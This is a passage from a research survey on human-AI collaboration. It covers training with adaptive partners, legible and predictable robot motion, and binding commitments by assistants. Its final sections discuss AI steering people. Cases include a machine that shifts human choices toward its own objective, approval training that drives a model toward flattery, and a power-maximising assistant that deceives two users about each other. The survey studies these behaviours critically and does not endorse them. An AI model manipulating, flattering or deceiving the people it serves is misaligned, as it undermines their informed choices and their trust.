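| LIAMX | 35% | 92% |

Each type of network played with level-1 cooks built from the same type, so the table cannot be used to rank the networks. But every network did better after training with partners who adapt, including those designed for other kinds of training. Such training also helped in a game where two players must stand beside the same fruit to pick it. In that game, NestRL succeeded 86% of the time with unfamiliar adaptive partners, compared with 58% for the best alternative, which trained only with fixed partners.

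Twenty-five people then played two rounds of five episodes with NestRL and two with PACE, the strongest alternative under its original training. They delivered a salad in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). Success rose over the five episodes with NestRL but stayed roughly flat with PACE. People also felt less rushed with NestRL and rated it more adaptive (4.4 out of 7, against 2.6 for PACE). This is the best evidence that practice with simulated adaptive partners carries over to real ones, but it comes from one small study of a simple game. The two systems were also compared as wholes, so the result does not isolate the effect of the training.

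### Waiting, leading and probing

The cooks' behaviour may explain why training with fixed partners was not enough. Level-1 cooks learned to wait, committing to a salad after their level-0 partner in 85.5% of episodes. Waiting makes sense with a partner who will go ahead regardless, but if both cooks wait, time runs out. The alternatives trained with fixed partners committed first in only 23% to 46% of episodes with level-1 cooks. This led to deadlocks like that of two level-1 parties in a corridor, because each cook was ready to accommodate a partner who would not adapt.

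The level-2 assistant learned to lead. It committed first in 79.6% of episodes, typically picking up an ingredient by the fourth step. When it led, its partner's first ingredient belonged to the same salad 84% of the time. Among episodes in which a salad reached the plate, those the assistant led were not significantly more successful than the others. This comparison excludes episodes in which no salad reached the plate, where leading may matter most.

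Leading works only if the partner can follow. In a harder version with six salads, each partner could make only two, and the assistant did not know which. The assistant learned to probe by picking up an ingredient and holding it, without committing to anything. Its partner typically responded after 12 steps if the partner could use the ingredient and after 29 if not. In 97.5% of the episodes in which the assistant put an ingredient on the plate, it did so only after the partner had handled something the partner could use.

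NestRL succeeded 77% of the time in this version, compared with 28% to 41% for the alternatives, though the researchers did not retrain the alternatives with adaptive partners here. The assistant's first ingredient suited its partner 87% of the time, perhaps because it remembered earlier episodes. Probing did not reliably correct a poor first choice. When the first ingredient did not suit the partner, the assistant switched in 61% of cases, and only 21% of those episodes succeeded.

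GPT-6.1, a general-purpose language model, was good at leading its partners but not at probing what they could do. The researchers gave it a written description of the kitchen, a record of earlier episodes and ready-made skills such as chopping, but did not train it on the game. It succeeded 100% of the time with fixed partners and 89% of the time with adaptive partners who could make every salad. With partners who could make only two salads, it succeeded 33% of the time. That rate rose from 16% in the first episode to 46% in the fifth as the model learned what each partner could do.

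*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) used a similar method, training level-1 partners on limited sets of conventions so that the final agent had to find out what each partner knew. It trained that agent with both level-0 and level-1 partners, much as a cognitive hierarchy assumes a mixture of lower levels. A mixture prepares an assistant for people who do not adapt, whereas NestRL trained its level-2 assistant only with level-1 partners. *ConventionPlay* outperformed existing methods when partners could adapt across several conventions, but its tests used fairly small sets of conventions.

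### Which model of the person to train with

All the partners in NestRL learned by maximising reward, as a rational person would. Laidlaw and colleagues tested how well such models represent people in their Minecraft building game, where the assistant must infer which of more than $10^{400}$ possible houses the person wants. They built eight models of the person:

- Two learned to build by maximising reward. One of these approximates the noisy rationality that $\beta$ describes in other models.
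- Three imitated recordings of five people. One used episodes in which people built alone, one used episodes in which an experienced player helped them, and one used both.
- Three combined these imitation models with a search for actions that earn more reward, a method called piKL.

The table compares four of them with real people. The prediction error is cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives more probability to what people actually did.

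| Model of the person | Prediction error | House finished after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, noisy rationality | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Reward only, with planning | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, all recordings | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning (piKL), all recordings | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The reward-only models built much faster than people and predicted people's actions badly. The imitation model predicted them best but built too slowly, because its small errors accumulated. Adding planning to the imitation model brought its pace close to people's, with little loss of accuracy.

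Laidlaw and colleagues then trained one assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all of them. Assistants trained with the reward-only models did worst, and those trained with piKL did best. This suggests a risk for any assistant that assumes the person is nearly rational, including pragmatic assistants that infer meaning from each move. However, the test somewhat favours assistants trained on recordings, because six of the eight simulated people came from the same recordings. Real people tried only one of the eight assistants, which had trained with a piKL model. Sixteen participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

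The researchers' formal model gives the person no memory, but they found that an imitation model predicted people better when it had a memory of earlier moves, with an error of 1.89 compared with 2.13 without memory. Memory lets a model reproduce some of the ways people responded to the helper in the recordings, but it doesn't let the model learn a new way of responding to a new assistant.

### Shared goals and hidden goals

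In NestRL the person can adapt, but both cooks know the goal and neither prefers one salad to another. *NestRL* lists hidden goals as future work. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant helps a person whose goal is hidden from it, but her behavior is fixed.

Combining the two is harder than adding one to the other, because adapting can hide what a person wants. Suppose she prefers either potato or tomato salad, and the assistant thinks each equally likely. It takes the lead by picking up a tomato, and she follows. An assistant that treats her as unchanging might assume that someone who prefers potato would pick tomato only 5% of the time. Seeing her follow, it would become 95% sure that she prefers tomato. If people who prefer potato in fact give way 60% of the time, the correct figure is

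$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 62.5\%.$$

An assistant that led often and took being followed as agreement would grow more and more confident in its own first guess.

Some recent work on assistance games lets the person respond to the assistant. But the pedagogic person that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe already knows how to calculate the assistant's belief, so she does not have to learn how the assistant works. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives guarantees for two parties who both learn, but does not claim that people learn the way those parties do.

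Language models could serve as more realistic training partners. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch an assistance game in which messages are the actions and a written task is the hidden goal. One language model plays the person, and another, which can see the task, judges whether the conversation completed it. The assistant would get no reward for fooling the simulated person. Here too, the simulated person could stay the same throughout training.

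Most simulated users today are language models instructed to play a role, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). Some open with a message from a real conversation or take on a personality, such as an impatient user who expects short answers. Developers can also train a simulator on real conversations. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) notes that this often reproduces human behaviour better but makes the simulator harder to adapt to a new assistant.

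Two recent simulators model some of the ways a person changes. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* trains simulated users to evaluate the assistant from their own point of view after each turn. *KnowSim* (2026) tracks how a simulated user's knowledge changes during a conversation and uses this to evaluate assistants. A simulated user who adapts would also need to carry their opinion of the assistant into the next task and change how they ask for help.

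NestRL's method suggests one way to build such a partner. Developers could give each simulated user a hidden task and train it to get help from several fixed assistants that interpret requests differently. They could then freeze the simulated users and train a new assistant with them. But the theorem on private signals might not apply, because it starts from hand-written policies that contain no such signals, while two copies of one language model may already share habits that people don't have. The new assistant could then do well with every simulated user and still misread a real one, so developers would have to test it with people who had time to adapt.

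## Predictable, legible and committed assistants

A person needs time to adapt to an assistant partly because she has to work out what it will do. The assistant can make this easier by acting as she expects or in ways that reveal its aim. It can also visibly rule out some of its future actions.

### When the expected path is ambiguous

Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two cups that stand close together. Someone who knows which cup it is heading for expects a straight path. Other observers can learn little from the start of a straight path, because the arm would set off in almost the same direction for either cup. If the arm swings wide to the right, they can tell sooner that it is heading for the right-hand cup, but the movement looks strange to anyone who already knew.

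Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa separated these two properties in 2013, and Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, restate their definitions. Predictability is how well a path matches what an observer expects when she knows the goal. Legibility is how quickly and confidently she can infer the goal from the part of the path she has seen. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, write the most predictable and the most legible path $\xi$ to a goal $g$ as

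$$\arg\max_{\xi} P(\xi \mid g) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \arg\max_{\xi} P(g \mid \xi).$$

By Bayes' rule, the predictable path and the legible path to $g$ are the same when an efficient path to $g$ would be very unlikely for an agent with any other goal. For example, in a corridor with an exit at each end, walking straight towards one exit is both expected and unambiguous.

The same conflict can arise with software. If a programmer knows that her assistant will rename a function, she expects it to start by reading the files that use the function. But if she doesn't know the plan and sees it reading those files, she can't tell whether it is preparing to rename the function or looking for a bug.

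### The legibility score

Scoring a path requires a model of the observer. In the usual model, which Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, also use, she assumes that the robot prefers efficient paths. If she starts with no idea of the goal, then after the robot has moved from $S$ to $Q$, her belief in each goal $G$ is

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) \propto \exp\big(C^*(S, G) - C^*(Q, G)\big),$$

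where $C^*$ is the cost of the best path between two points. Her belief depends on how much closer the robot has come to each goal. The cost of the path so far is the same whichever goal she considers, so it cancels out.

Suppose cost is distance, and the cups are 10 units ahead of the arm, with one cup 2 units to the left and the other 2 units to the right. Halfway along the straight path to the right-hand cup, the arm is 5.1 units from that cup and 5.8 from the other, so the observer's belief in the right-hand cup is 68%. If the arm instead swings out to a point 5 units ahead and 3 to the right, it is still 5.1 units from the right-hand cup but 7.1 from the other, and her belief is 88%. This path is 7% longer than the straight one.

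The legibility score is a weighted average over time of her belief in the true goal $g^*$:

$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\sum_t w_t\, P(g^* \mid \xi_{0 \to t})}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

The weights $w_t$ fall over time, because information is more useful when it comes early. The table uses invented beliefs at four moments.

| Moment | Weight | Belief, straight path | Belief, curved path |
|---|---|---|---|
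| 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Score | | 0.625 | 0.844 |

Most of the difference between the scores comes from the first two moments. An observer who knew the goal from the start would have a belief of 1 throughout, so both paths would score 1 and the curved path would only take longer.

The legibility score doesn't limit how far the robot may swing out. *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020) reports that Dragan and colleagues therefore added a penalty for long paths. Yammanuru and colleagues show that some limit is needed, because the longer their program spent improving a path's legibility, the more extreme the path became.

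### Observers who expect exaggeration

The score assumes that the observer thinks the robot is merely efficient. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) makes this assumption explicit. The paper's agent plans for an observer who expects it to pursue some task, with occasional mistakes, and does not consider that it may be acting for her benefit. In level-k terms, the efficient robot is at level 0, this observer is at level 1 and the legible robot is at level 2. An observer who has worked with a legible robot for a while may reach level 3 and expect it to exaggerate.

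She would then interpret the same movement differently. Suppose there are three cups in a row, she thinks the arm is equally likely to be reaching for any of them, and it starts by moving slightly to the right. The table gives invented probabilities of this movement for each cup.

| | Left cup | Middle cup | Right cup | Her belief in the right cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects an efficient arm | 0% | 20% | 60% | 75% |
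| Expects an exaggerating arm | 0% | 20% | 10% | 33% |

If an observer knows that an arm exaggerates its movements, a slight movement suggests it is reaching for the middle cup, because it would have swung much further for the right-hand one. A pragmatic assistant interprets a person's signals in the same way, by considering what the person would have done if they had meant something else.

This makes legibility hard to withdraw. If an update made the arm efficient again, newcomers would understand it about as well as any other efficient arm, but experienced users would misread it. Yammanuru and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the observer never changes, while real observers revise their predictions as they see more of a robot's behaviour.

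An observer might also decide that an odd movement has no purpose. Lepers and colleagues treat avoiding this impression as a separate property, called explicability. They add random behaviour to the observer's list of possible explanations and penalise the agent more the likelier she thinks that explanation is. A path that clearly points to one cup rather than another could still score badly on this measure if it looks like a malfunction.

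### Whether legible movement changes what people do

Early studies often showed people part of a movement and asked them to guess the goal. An assistant's designer also needs to know whether those guesses change what people do. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that they mostly did not. Sixty people each watched a robot arm place 64 coloured shapes and pushed it towards the right hole when they thought it was going wrong. The arm's planned movements would have succeeded 25% of the time for half the participants and 75% for the others. Its paths were legible, predictable or deliberately misleading.

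Legible paths did not make people significantly better at judging when to step in, and the researchers found no evidence that people stepped in earlier. The arm's record of success mattered more. People missed 11% of the necessary corrections with the arm that usually failed and 3% with the one that usually succeeded. They also made more unnecessary corrections to the better arm (10%) than to the worse one (2%). The researchers had predicted the opposite, because they expected people to trust the better arm and leave it alone. They suggest that people held it to a higher standard.

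The timing of the corrections may explain why legibility made so little difference. With predictable and legible paths, people typically waited to correct the arm until it had covered between 84% and 96% of its path. By then the goal is clear even from a straight path, as at the fourth moment in the table of scores. In half of the planned failures, the arm also missed the holes altogether, which made a path designed to show its target hole less useful. With only ten people in each condition, the study could also have missed a real effect.

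Legibility had a clear effect when people had a reason to act early. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied robots that help a person steer towards an object. The robot guesses which object she wants and adopts it as its own goal, so its movement can reveal its guess. It favours movements that a person heading for that object would be much more likely to make than a person heading for the object most easily confused with it.

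In a simulation with 20 people, the researchers paused each trial halfway and asked which of two objects the robot had inferred the person wanted. People were right 54% of the time with ordinary help, hardly better than guessing, and 96% with moderately legible help. Fifteen people then steered a real arm towards one of two boxes 8 cm apart. With legible help they used the controls 27% less, because they could let go once they saw that the arm was heading for the right box. However, each reach took 12% longer (11.1 seconds, against 9.9).

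Goyal and colleagues tested people who had to act immediately. Forty-five participants walked back and forth along a narrow hallway while a robot came the other way. The researchers compared five ways for the robot to move. For each encounter, they measured how long before their closest point the person and the robot were on course to pass each other comfortably. Participants also rated the robot's competence on a nine-point scale.

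| What the robot's movement signalled | Seconds before the closest point | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Its destination | 0.08 | 4.6 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 | 5.1 |
| A passing side, chosen at random and then fixed | 1.22 | 5.1 |
| A passing side, adjusted to the person's movement | 1.16 | 5.7 |
| A passing side that reinforced the one emerging between them | 1.63 | 5.8 |

Signalling the destination did not help, because the robot could only be going to the other end of the hallway. People needed to know which side it would take. An early move to one side solves the same problem for the person and the delivery robot who keep stepping into each other's way.

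The timing measure was a later addition to the analysis and does not isolate what people inferred. A robot that moves aside early creates room to pass even if the person learns nothing from its movement, and the robots that signalled a side also did more of the avoiding. However, people walked more smoothly with the three signalling robots than with the one that signalled nothing, which suggests that the encounters were easier for them too. Their answers afterwards did not reflect this, with no significant difference in how quickly they felt able to tell where each robot was going.

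Another 45 people walked the hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it. In the model, distraction weakens every inference by dividing the differences in cost by a number $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 4$, the beliefs of 68% and 88% in the two-cup example would fall to 55% and 62%, so the curved path would help much less. In the experiment, distraction did not detectably reduce the benefit of legible movement. The two adaptive robots still cleared the way about one to one and a half seconds earlier than the robot that signalled nothing, although distracted people rated all three about the same.

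### Several observers

A movement that is clear to one person may be hidden from another. Yammanuru and colleagues score a path's legibility separately for each observer, using only the part she can see. In one simulated room, the path most legible to someone with a full view scored 0.33 for an observer who could see only part of the room. A straight path scored 0.44 because it stayed in her view longer, and a path planned for her scored 0.45.

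These results come from simulations without human participants, and the gain over the straight path was tiny. But they show that making an assistant more legible to one person can make it less legible to another. The same planner can also mislead observers the designer does not trust.

### Showing a plan before acting

Software can reveal its aim by describing what it is about to do, without taking a longer route. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studied language-model agents that work this way on everyday tasks such as planning a trip or exchanging currency. The agent writes a plan as a list of steps, which the person can edit. It then turns the plan into actions and presents them one at a time.

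A clear plan raises her belief in the true goal before the first action, when the legibility score gives that belief the most weight. It also lets her correct a misunderstanding while that is still easy. The main drawbacks are that she has to spend time reading the plan and may approve a plausible one without checking it.

A plan also doesn't fully determine the actions that follow. The researchers assessed the quality of the plan separately from the accuracy of the actions, and an agent can do well on one but badly on the other. A step such as "pay the hotel" doesn't specify which account the agent will use. Unless something prevents the agent from departing from the plan, the person still has to allow for it doing so.

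### Why an assistant would bind itself

A commitment removes that possibility. Heitzig and Potham prove that an assistant that maximises goal-attainment power has a reason to make one. They assume that the assistant can visibly bind itself to any deterministic policy. They also assume that the person is perfectly rational but gives some probability to every action the assistant has not ruled out, so she has to plan around all of them.

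The core of the proof compares what happens with and without a commitment:

1. Work out which policy the assistant would follow if it committed to nothing, and let it commit to exactly that policy. Its behaviour is then the same in both cases.
2. If the person also behaved the same in both cases, she would be equally likely to reach each of her possible goals.
3. After the commitment, however, she knows what the assistant will do. She can choose the best plan for its actual policy, and for every goal this plan is at least as good as the one she made while guessing.
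4. Her power rises with her chance of reaching each goal. The commitment therefore cannot lower it, and raises it whenever knowing the policy leads her to a better plan.

An assistant that maximises channel capacity has no such reason, because a promise to do what it would have done anyway changes only her expectations, and channel capacity does not depend on them.

Heitzig and Potham also state that this commitment is the best one available, which is not true in general. Suppose the person and the assistant must each choose a file format at the same time. The work succeeds every time if both choose the new format, 60% of the time if both choose the old one, and never if they differ. She expects the assistant to use the old format, so she uses it too, and the assistant's best response is to match her. Committing to the old format would keep the success rate at 60%, while committing to the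 new one would lead her to switch and raise it to 100%. The assistant still has reason to make a commitment, but to find the best one, it has to predict how she would respond to each.

### Labels on the two buttons

In the example of two unmarked buttons and two doors, the assistant can commit itself by labelling the buttons, if it cannot then depart from the labels. The labels don't need to be binding if the person has no other way through the doors, because she will follow them as long as she thinks they are probably right.

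A binding label matters when she has an alternative. Suppose she also has a key that opens the door of her choice 80% of the time, and she has time for only one attempt. She will use the buttons only if she is more than 80% sure of the labels. If the labels are accurate but she is only 70% sure of them, she uses the key, and her power is 1.19 bits, again counting "stay" as a goal. If she can see that the wiring prevents the assistant from opening the wrong door, she presses the button, and her power is 1.58 bits.

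Heitzig and Potham extend the idea to an assistant with fewer buttons than she has possible goals. Each button's label names a policy, and pressing the button binds the assistant to it. The assistant should choose the set of labels that best covers her goals. For example, suppose she might want any one of six doors open, with three on each side of a hall. Two buttons that each open one door would give her 1 bit of power over these goals. Two buttons that each open all the doors on one side would give her 2.58 bits, as long as she doesn't mind the other doors being open. With many goals, the assistant could look for good labels by grouping the goals, finding the best policy for each group, moving each goal to the group whose policy serves it best, and repeating.

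The result assumes that there is only one person, who understands and believes the commitment and cares only about what the assistant does, not whether it is bound. It also assumes that the assistant always picks the action its model rates highest and that the person plans perfectly, since someone who grows careless when she feels safe could do worse after a commitment. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that an assistant usually could not communicate a complicated policy in full.

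Real commitments therefore have to be simple. A permission setting that prevents a code assistant from deleting files is a real commitment, because the programmer can see it and the assistant cannot override it. She can then let the assistant work without first making a copy of everything. She might also skip the copy if the assistant promised in chat not to delete files and she trusted it, but that promise does not bind the assistant.

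### What clarity costs

Legible movement is slower, and the delay has no benefit when the goal is already obvious. In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026), a robot takes an exaggerated, legible path only if another possible goal lies in a zone around the direct route to its own. Otherwise it takes an efficient path. Shi and colleagues instead let the designer set how much a path reveals, on a scale from ambiguous to legible. Both groups tested their methods only in simulation.

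More legibility is not always better for the person. In the simulation by Liu, Li and colleagues, people found the most legible help more intuitive than moderately legible help (8.4 out of 10 versus 6.7), but rated collaboration with the two about equally. Some found the most legible version too assertive.

Simple commitments reduce an assistant's flexibility. The assistant avoids this loss in the formal result because the policy it commits to can specify a different response for every situation. Suppose the labels bind the assistant to open one particular door, but in a share $f$ of cases that door is jammed and the assistant could have let her in another way. She gets through with probability $1 - f$ with the labels, compared with 80% using the key. The commitment is worthwhile if $f$ is below 20%, or below a lower figure if being stuck at a jammed door is worse than failing with the key.

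In the hallway experiment, the robot with a fixed passing side cleared the way about as early as the one that adapted to the person's movement, but people rated it less competent and felt more discomfort with it. One participant complained that it "didn't adapt to my walking style". The robot had not announced which side it would take, however, so people could not plan around it as they could with a visible commitment.

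A legible path helps the person notice sooner that the arm is heading for the wrong cup, but she also needs enough control to stop it. In Liu, Li and colleagues' system, her share of control falls from 60% to 20% as the robot becomes certain of her goal and gets close to it. If she then pushed straight back at full speed, the arm would still move towards the wrong object at 60% of full speed. Her push would also make the robot less certain, which would return some control to her, but perhaps not in time. The researchers did not test such confident mistakes, and they warn that legible help could make them harder for her to ignore.

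## The line between helping people and steering them

An assistant that can predict how a person will react to its movements, labels or warnings can also choose among them to get the reaction it wants. Let $r(\pi)$ be the policy she settles on after adapting to the assistant's policy $\pi$. An assistant that plans for her adaptation solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; U\big(r(\pi), \pi\big),$$

where $U$ is whatever its designers have it pursue. If $U$ is her own goal, this is just careful planning. If $U$ is something else, such as how long she keeps using the product, the same calculation finds the policy under which her best response serves that purpose.

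### Three games against a hidden machine

In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023), Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden tested whether a machine can do this with real people. They published a later version with the same main conclusion in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025.

Participants moved a cursor left or right and tried to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible. The bar's height showed their cost, which depended on the cursor's position $x$ and on a number $y$ that the machine chose and they could not see. The machine had a cost of its own:

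$$c_P = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + \tfrac{7}{30}y^2 - \tfrac{1}{3}xy + \tfrac{2}{15}x - \tfrac{22}{75}y + \tfrac{12}{125}, \qquad c_M = \tfrac{1}{2}y^2 + x^2 - xy.$$

The person's cost is lowest at $x = 0.1$ and $y = 0.7$, while the machine's is lowest when both numbers are 0. Each of three groups of 20 people played against a machine that adapted in a different way. The table lists the outcomes that game theory predicts, with costs calculated from the two formulas.

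| Outcome | What it means | $x$, $y$ | Her cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Neither side can do better by changing its own number alone | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led Stackelberg | The machine responds to her number, and she chooses it with that response in mind | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectural variations | Each side correctly expects how the other will respond to a change, and does its best given that | 0.28, 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
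| Reverse Stackelberg | The machine chooses a rule for responding to her, knowing that she will adapt to the rule | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the machine moved its number a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the person's number 60 times a second. Each person played with seven values of $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ was 0, the machine stayed at −0.2 and people settled near −0.2, the Nash outcome. When $\alpha$ was 1, the machine copied the person's number at once, so moving the cursor changed both numbers, and people settled near 0.2, the human-led Stackelberg outcome, which is better for them. They could find it without a theory of the machine because they could see where the bar was shortest. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024) uses the same two equilibria to predict how an AI's speed of adaptation affects play.

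In the second experiment, the machine followed a rule, $y = Lx$ plus a constant. To build a simple model of the person, it played two rounds with slightly different constants and measured how much her number changed when its own did. It then switched to the best rule for a person who responded that way, she adapted to the new rule, and the process repeated ten times. In theory, the slope $L$ rises from 1 to 1.17, then to 1.26, and approaches 1.35. A steeper slope lets her pull the machine further towards the 0.7 she wants. By the end, the slopes matched the prediction, though people's actions fell slightly short of it. The change helped the person and hurt the machine. The machine had modelled her correctly and responded optimally to that model, but it did not account for how she would adapt to its next rule.

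The third machine did not model her at all. It played two rounds with slightly different slopes, compared its own costs and moved the slope in the cheaper direction. Repeating this took play close to the machine's optimum. When $y = Lx$, her best action is

$$x = \frac{22L - 10}{35L^2 - 50L + 75},$$

which is 0 when $L = 5/11$. With the original slope of 1, moving the cursor from 0 to 0.2 would cut her cost from 0.096 to 0.080. With a slope of 5/11, the same move would raise it to 0.112, so she does best to stay at 0. She responds optimally throughout, and the machine gets what it wants by changing what her actions lead to.

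In the 2023 version, the test statistics for the third experiment are consistent with about ten data points, half the stated number of people. The result has support beyond that sample, because Chasnov and colleagues got the same pattern when the machine started by ignoring the person, when they gave it nine different targets, and when they used cost functions of a different form.

### What the games leave out

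Whether the third machine harmed people depends on what it is compared with. At the machine's optimum, a person's predicted cost is higher than with a machine that copied her (the human-led Stackelberg outcome) but lower than with one that stayed at −0.2 (the Nash outcome).

The researchers also assigned each participant a goal and paid her a fixed $2 however well she played. She could not question the machine, refuse its help or choose a different goal. Someone using a real assistant might notice the steering over several weeks and stop using it. None of the few written comments from the third experiment mentioned being steered, but Chasnov and colleagues did not report asking about it. The games therefore show that a machine can move people's actions to a point that serves its objective, but not how people would feel about this or whether a machine could change what they want.

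### Learning to influence from feedback

Training a language model on users' approval resembles the third experiment, because it reinforces whatever raises the score. Suppose users approve of 70% of replies that point out a flaw in their plan and 80% of replies that praise the plan. If the model praises with probability $q$, its approval rate is $0.7 + 0.1q$. More praise always raises the score, so training pushes $q$ towards 1, even if the model has no theory of mind and no intention to influence anyone. People then go ahead with flawed plans. If users come to expect praise and then approve of only 60% of critical replies, the rate becomes $0.6 + 0.2q$ and the incentive to praise doubles.

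*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes misalignment that emerges when language models compete for audiences. This competition rewards a model for what people choose, whether or not the choice is good for them. The paper supports the concern about feedback, but because its setting is different, it does not show how large the effect would be for an assistant working with one person over time.

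Measuring such influence requires looking at both the model and the person. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the US, the UK and India. It measures how readily a model uses manipulative techniques (propensity) separately from how much people's beliefs and behaviour change (efficacy). The two can differ, because a model could use these techniques often without persuading anyone, or rarely but with great effect. A satisfaction score would not distinguish these cases and might rise in both.

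### Why aiming at her power is not enough

An assistant that maximises people's power to attain their goals has no preferred outcome to steer them towards, but it can still gain from deceiving them. Heitzig and Potham expect their agent might give people false beliefs about one another when accurate beliefs would make them less able to reach their goals. They suggest this could happen in coordination games, and in dilemmas where the best joint result is far from any equilibrium.

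Suppose Ana and Ben each catch a serious bug 80% of the time when they check a release, and each tends to skip the check if the other is doing it. When they know each other's plans, only one of them checks. If the assistant falsely tells each that the other is too busy, both check, and together they catch the bug 96% of the time. Both are more likely to get a working release, so their measured power over that goal rises. The hours they lose count against the lie only if the assistant's list of possible goals includes something else they could have done with the time.

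Heitzig and Potham propose a penalty for the gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the assistant's own model predicts. If Ana thinks there is a 5% chance that Ben will check, and the model predicts 95%, the gap measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 3.8 bits. The assistant could reduce the penalty by telling Ana what it expects Ben to do, which the penalty is meant to encourage.

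The penalty has several gaps. It covers only beliefs about other people, so it would not stop the assistant from letting someone think that a sturdy mechanism is fragile. It also treats the assistant's model as the truth, so if the model is wrong about Ben and Ana is right, the penalty counts her belief as an error. A large enough gain in power could also outweigh the penalty.

A lie that becomes true when people act on it could escape the penalty. Suppose Ana and Ben would both prefer a new file format, but each expects the other to keep the old one. The assistant tells each that the other has already decided to switch. Both then switch, so their expectations of each other are now correct. The assistant could have got the same result honestly by proposing the switch to both at once.

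Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such manipulation is undesirable, because their agent would do it only when it raises people's total power. But the assistant calculates that total from its own model of people and their goals. If the model is wrong, people with false beliefs are less able to notice the mistake.

### Four tests for acceptable influence

Designers could judge an assistant's influence by whether the person's beliefs become more accurate, whether she would endorse the influence if told about it, whether she can still reach goals the assistant did not favour, and whether she keeps her power if the assistant is removed. The table applies these tests to the robot that nudged people towards a different bottle, an arm that exaggerates its movements to be understood, and the machine in the third cost game.

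| Test | Nudging robot | Exaggerating arm | Third machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate beliefs | About its aim, but perhaps not about the bottles | Yes | Needs no false belief |
| Endorsement if told | Depends on the reason | Probably | Probably not |
| Other goals still reachable | Mostly, if she insists early | Yes | Her best result is worse than with a copying machine |
| Power after removal | Unknown | Mostly kept | Kept |

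The exaggerating arm does best on the accuracy test, because it exaggerates only to reveal its real goal. The nudging robot also reveals where it is heading, but gives no reason. Nikolaidis and colleagues had in mind cases where one bottle is too heavy or the robot is less sure where that bottle is. But in their experiment, the robot's preferred bottle had no such advantage, so anyone who concluded that it was easier to grasp was mistaken.

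The test misses influence that works without false beliefs. In the third cost game, the bar showed each person her true cost the whole time. An assistant could also steer someone with true statements alone, by mentioning only the advantages of the option it prefers.

A person would probably accept a nudge away from a bottle that the robot was about to drop, but she might feel differently if she learned that the robot preferred the other bottle only because she had not chosen it. Participants knew something about the influence, since the researchers had told them that the robot "has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. Only one of those who changed bottles gave a reason unrelated to what the robot did. But nobody asked participants whether they would have agreed to the nudge if they had known how the robot valued the bottles.

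Their trust ratings are a poor way to answer that question. The paper describes giving the warning to people whose robot could adapt to them, but not to those whose robot always went for the other bottle. The warning may therefore explain part of the difference in trust between these groups.

The user's endorsement is least reliable as a test when the assistant can change what she wants. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's objectives become part of the user's preferences through long interaction. She would then sincerely endorse the result. Asking her before the influence begins avoids this problem, but it also lets her earlier preferences rule out changes she might have good reason to welcome, such as coming to enjoy a difficult subject.

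The nudging robot leaves other goals open to people who insist on them from the start, but it may not for people who insist too late. The exaggerating arm doesn't rule out any goals by itself, although it might if it also took over the controls.

A designer could make this test precise by calculating goal-attainment capability for each possible goal, including those the assistant does not favour, and checking that none falls far below a baseline. The hard part is choosing the baseline. The third machine fails if the baseline is a machine that copies the person, but passes if it is a machine that stays at −0.2, because the person's cost is lower with the third machine than with that one.

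Once the robot was removed, the person could still use what she had learned if it had explained why one bottle was unsafe, but not if she had only learned to follow its movements. The study did not test people without the robot. Someone used to the exaggerating arm would lose little without it, though they would have to learn to read its replacement's movements.

Heitzig and Potham suggest building this test into the assistant's planning by having it assume that at every step there is a small chance it will stop working. They want that chance to exceed $1 - \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the assistant's discount factor, so it would be more than 1% if $\gamma = 0.99$. For example, doing a task for her might give her 3 bits of power while the assistant still works and none afterwards, but teaching her might give her 2.5 bits while it works and 2 afterwards. If we average these by probability, teaching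 is better when the chance that the assistant is still working is below 80%. They also suggest having the assistant assume that it might become corrupted and start minimising people's power, which would discourage it from making itself hard to remove.

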